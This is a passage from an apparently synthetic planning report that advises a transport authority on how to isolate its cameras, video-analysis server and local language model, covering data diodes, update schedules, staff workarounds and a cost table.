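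The best hosted models are also ahead of the best downloadable ones. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, against two hosted models released one to two months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kimi did about as well on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. By late June, Uren thought that a local model such as Qwen 3.6 could match the automation a hacker had achieved with the two hosted models. That suggests a lag of about half a year for routine hacking, based on one columnist's judgement. The lag may be longer for harder work, and an isolated operator also needs time to import and test the model.

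Some governments avoid the capability gap by having a model as capable as the hosted ones installed on their own networks, as US agencies have with Microsoft's model and Claude Gov. The supplier has to let a copy of its most valuable product run outside its control. The customer needs cleared staff and a data centre approved for secret material, and somebody has to test each new version. A transport authority is unlikely to get this arrangement.

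Isolation also ends the supplier's help. A camera maker can't warn the operator of an attack on a camera it can't see. A data diode that only lets data out restores some of this help by sending logs to people who can read them, and the NCSC suggests keeping such a link running even when a site cuts all its other connections.

For repairs, the agency recommends a brokered connection through an intermediate machine, similar to the remote-support arrangement in the authority's contracts. That works on a separate internal network, but a technician has to travel to a system behind a diode or an air gap, so the contract has to provide for site visits.

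Staff may bypass the rules when the approved route is slow. *Balancing sovereignty and agility*, by Flanagan of Everfox, a company that works in secure data sharing, describes delays and manual workarounds as common in defence organisations that move data between separate systems. A city is a different setting, but its staff could face the same temptation. An engineer who needs a file today, and has been told to wait for the monthly import, may use a USB drive instead. NIST suggests disabling unused ports, with locks or even epoxy, but that won't stop someone photographing the screen and pasting the text into a public chatbot. A same-day route for small files, with the same scan and log as the monthly import, would probably do more to remove the motive.

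### Three decisions for the transport authority

The authority has two GPU servers and should begin by running video analysis on one and the language model on the other, because models that share a machine also have to share a level of isolation. This leaves no redundancy, since neither server can take over from the other without breaking the separation.

The 400 cameras, the video management server and the control-room screens go on a network with no inbound connections and one data diode that sends alarms and logs out to the office. They need nothing from the internet in daily use, and their worst flaws have been ones a stranger could exploit over a network. Importing updates monthly is enough, except for urgent fixes to the video decoder. Switches still have to refuse unknown devices.

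That choice requires cameras that can record without their maker's cloud. If the bench test shows that they can't, the authority should allow only the maker's addresses through a filter until it can replace the cameras. If the police need live pictures, the diode can carry video out as well. Depots that connect over a phone company's network would need encrypted links, and the authority could no longer call the result an air gap.

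The video-analysis server sits behind the same diode because it needs the video. A firewall in front of it allows only incoming video and outgoing alerts to the control room, which keeps an outsider from logging in and turning the alerts off. The case for isolation would be weaker if the vendor's new versions were clearly better at spotting people. Receiving each one weeks late would then be a safety risk, and a separate internal network with brokered vendor access might be safer. If the alerts stopped trains automatically, longer testing would be worth the delay.

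The language model needs less isolation than the cameras, although it holds the names of passengers and staff. People search it from their office computers all day, and if they had to walk to a separate terminal, some would copy reports into a public chatbot instead. The model therefore goes on a separate internal network with no route to the internet. Named office computers can open the search page, and the server takes updates from the authority's internal mirror every week after two days of testing. Fixes arrive in 5.5 days on average, and the delay matters because an intruder on an office computer could reach the server.

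If the reports also contained station security plans, the authority should accept the terminals and the full air gap. If it removed the names and found the local model too weak, a hosted model behind an outbound filter would be reasonable.

The authority should also be able to cut more connections in a crisis. Australia's cyber agency now wants operators of critical infrastructure to be able to run vital systems fully disconnected for three months, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infra*, though one of the agency's directors called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience". The cameras and the analysis server could meet that target if their licences don't expire during those months. Trains run without the report search, so the language model isn't vital and staff can unplug it from the office network.

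The costs below are round planning assumptions, not quotes. They are based on an engineer costing $150,000 a year for 220 working days, or about $680 a day, and $2,500 per vendor visit. They leave out the two GPU servers, which the authority already owns.

| Part | Isolation | One-off cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and video server | Outward diode | $30,000 for the diode, collecting computer and scanning station | $25,000 for three staff days a month |
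| Video-analysis server | Behind the same diode | $40,000 for a test machine with the same kind of GPU | $18,000 for one staff day a month and four vendor visits |
| Language model | Separate internal network | $15,000 for a firewall and the mirror | $18,000 for half a staff day a week |

Spread over five years, the equipment adds $17,000 a year to the $61,000 of running costs, for a total of $78,000. About two-thirds of that is staff time, so doubling the price of the diode would hardly change the total, but a second monthly import would raise it noticeably. The authority also has to train at least two people. If only one knows the procedure, a 22-day delay could stretch to nearly two months when that person is on holiday.
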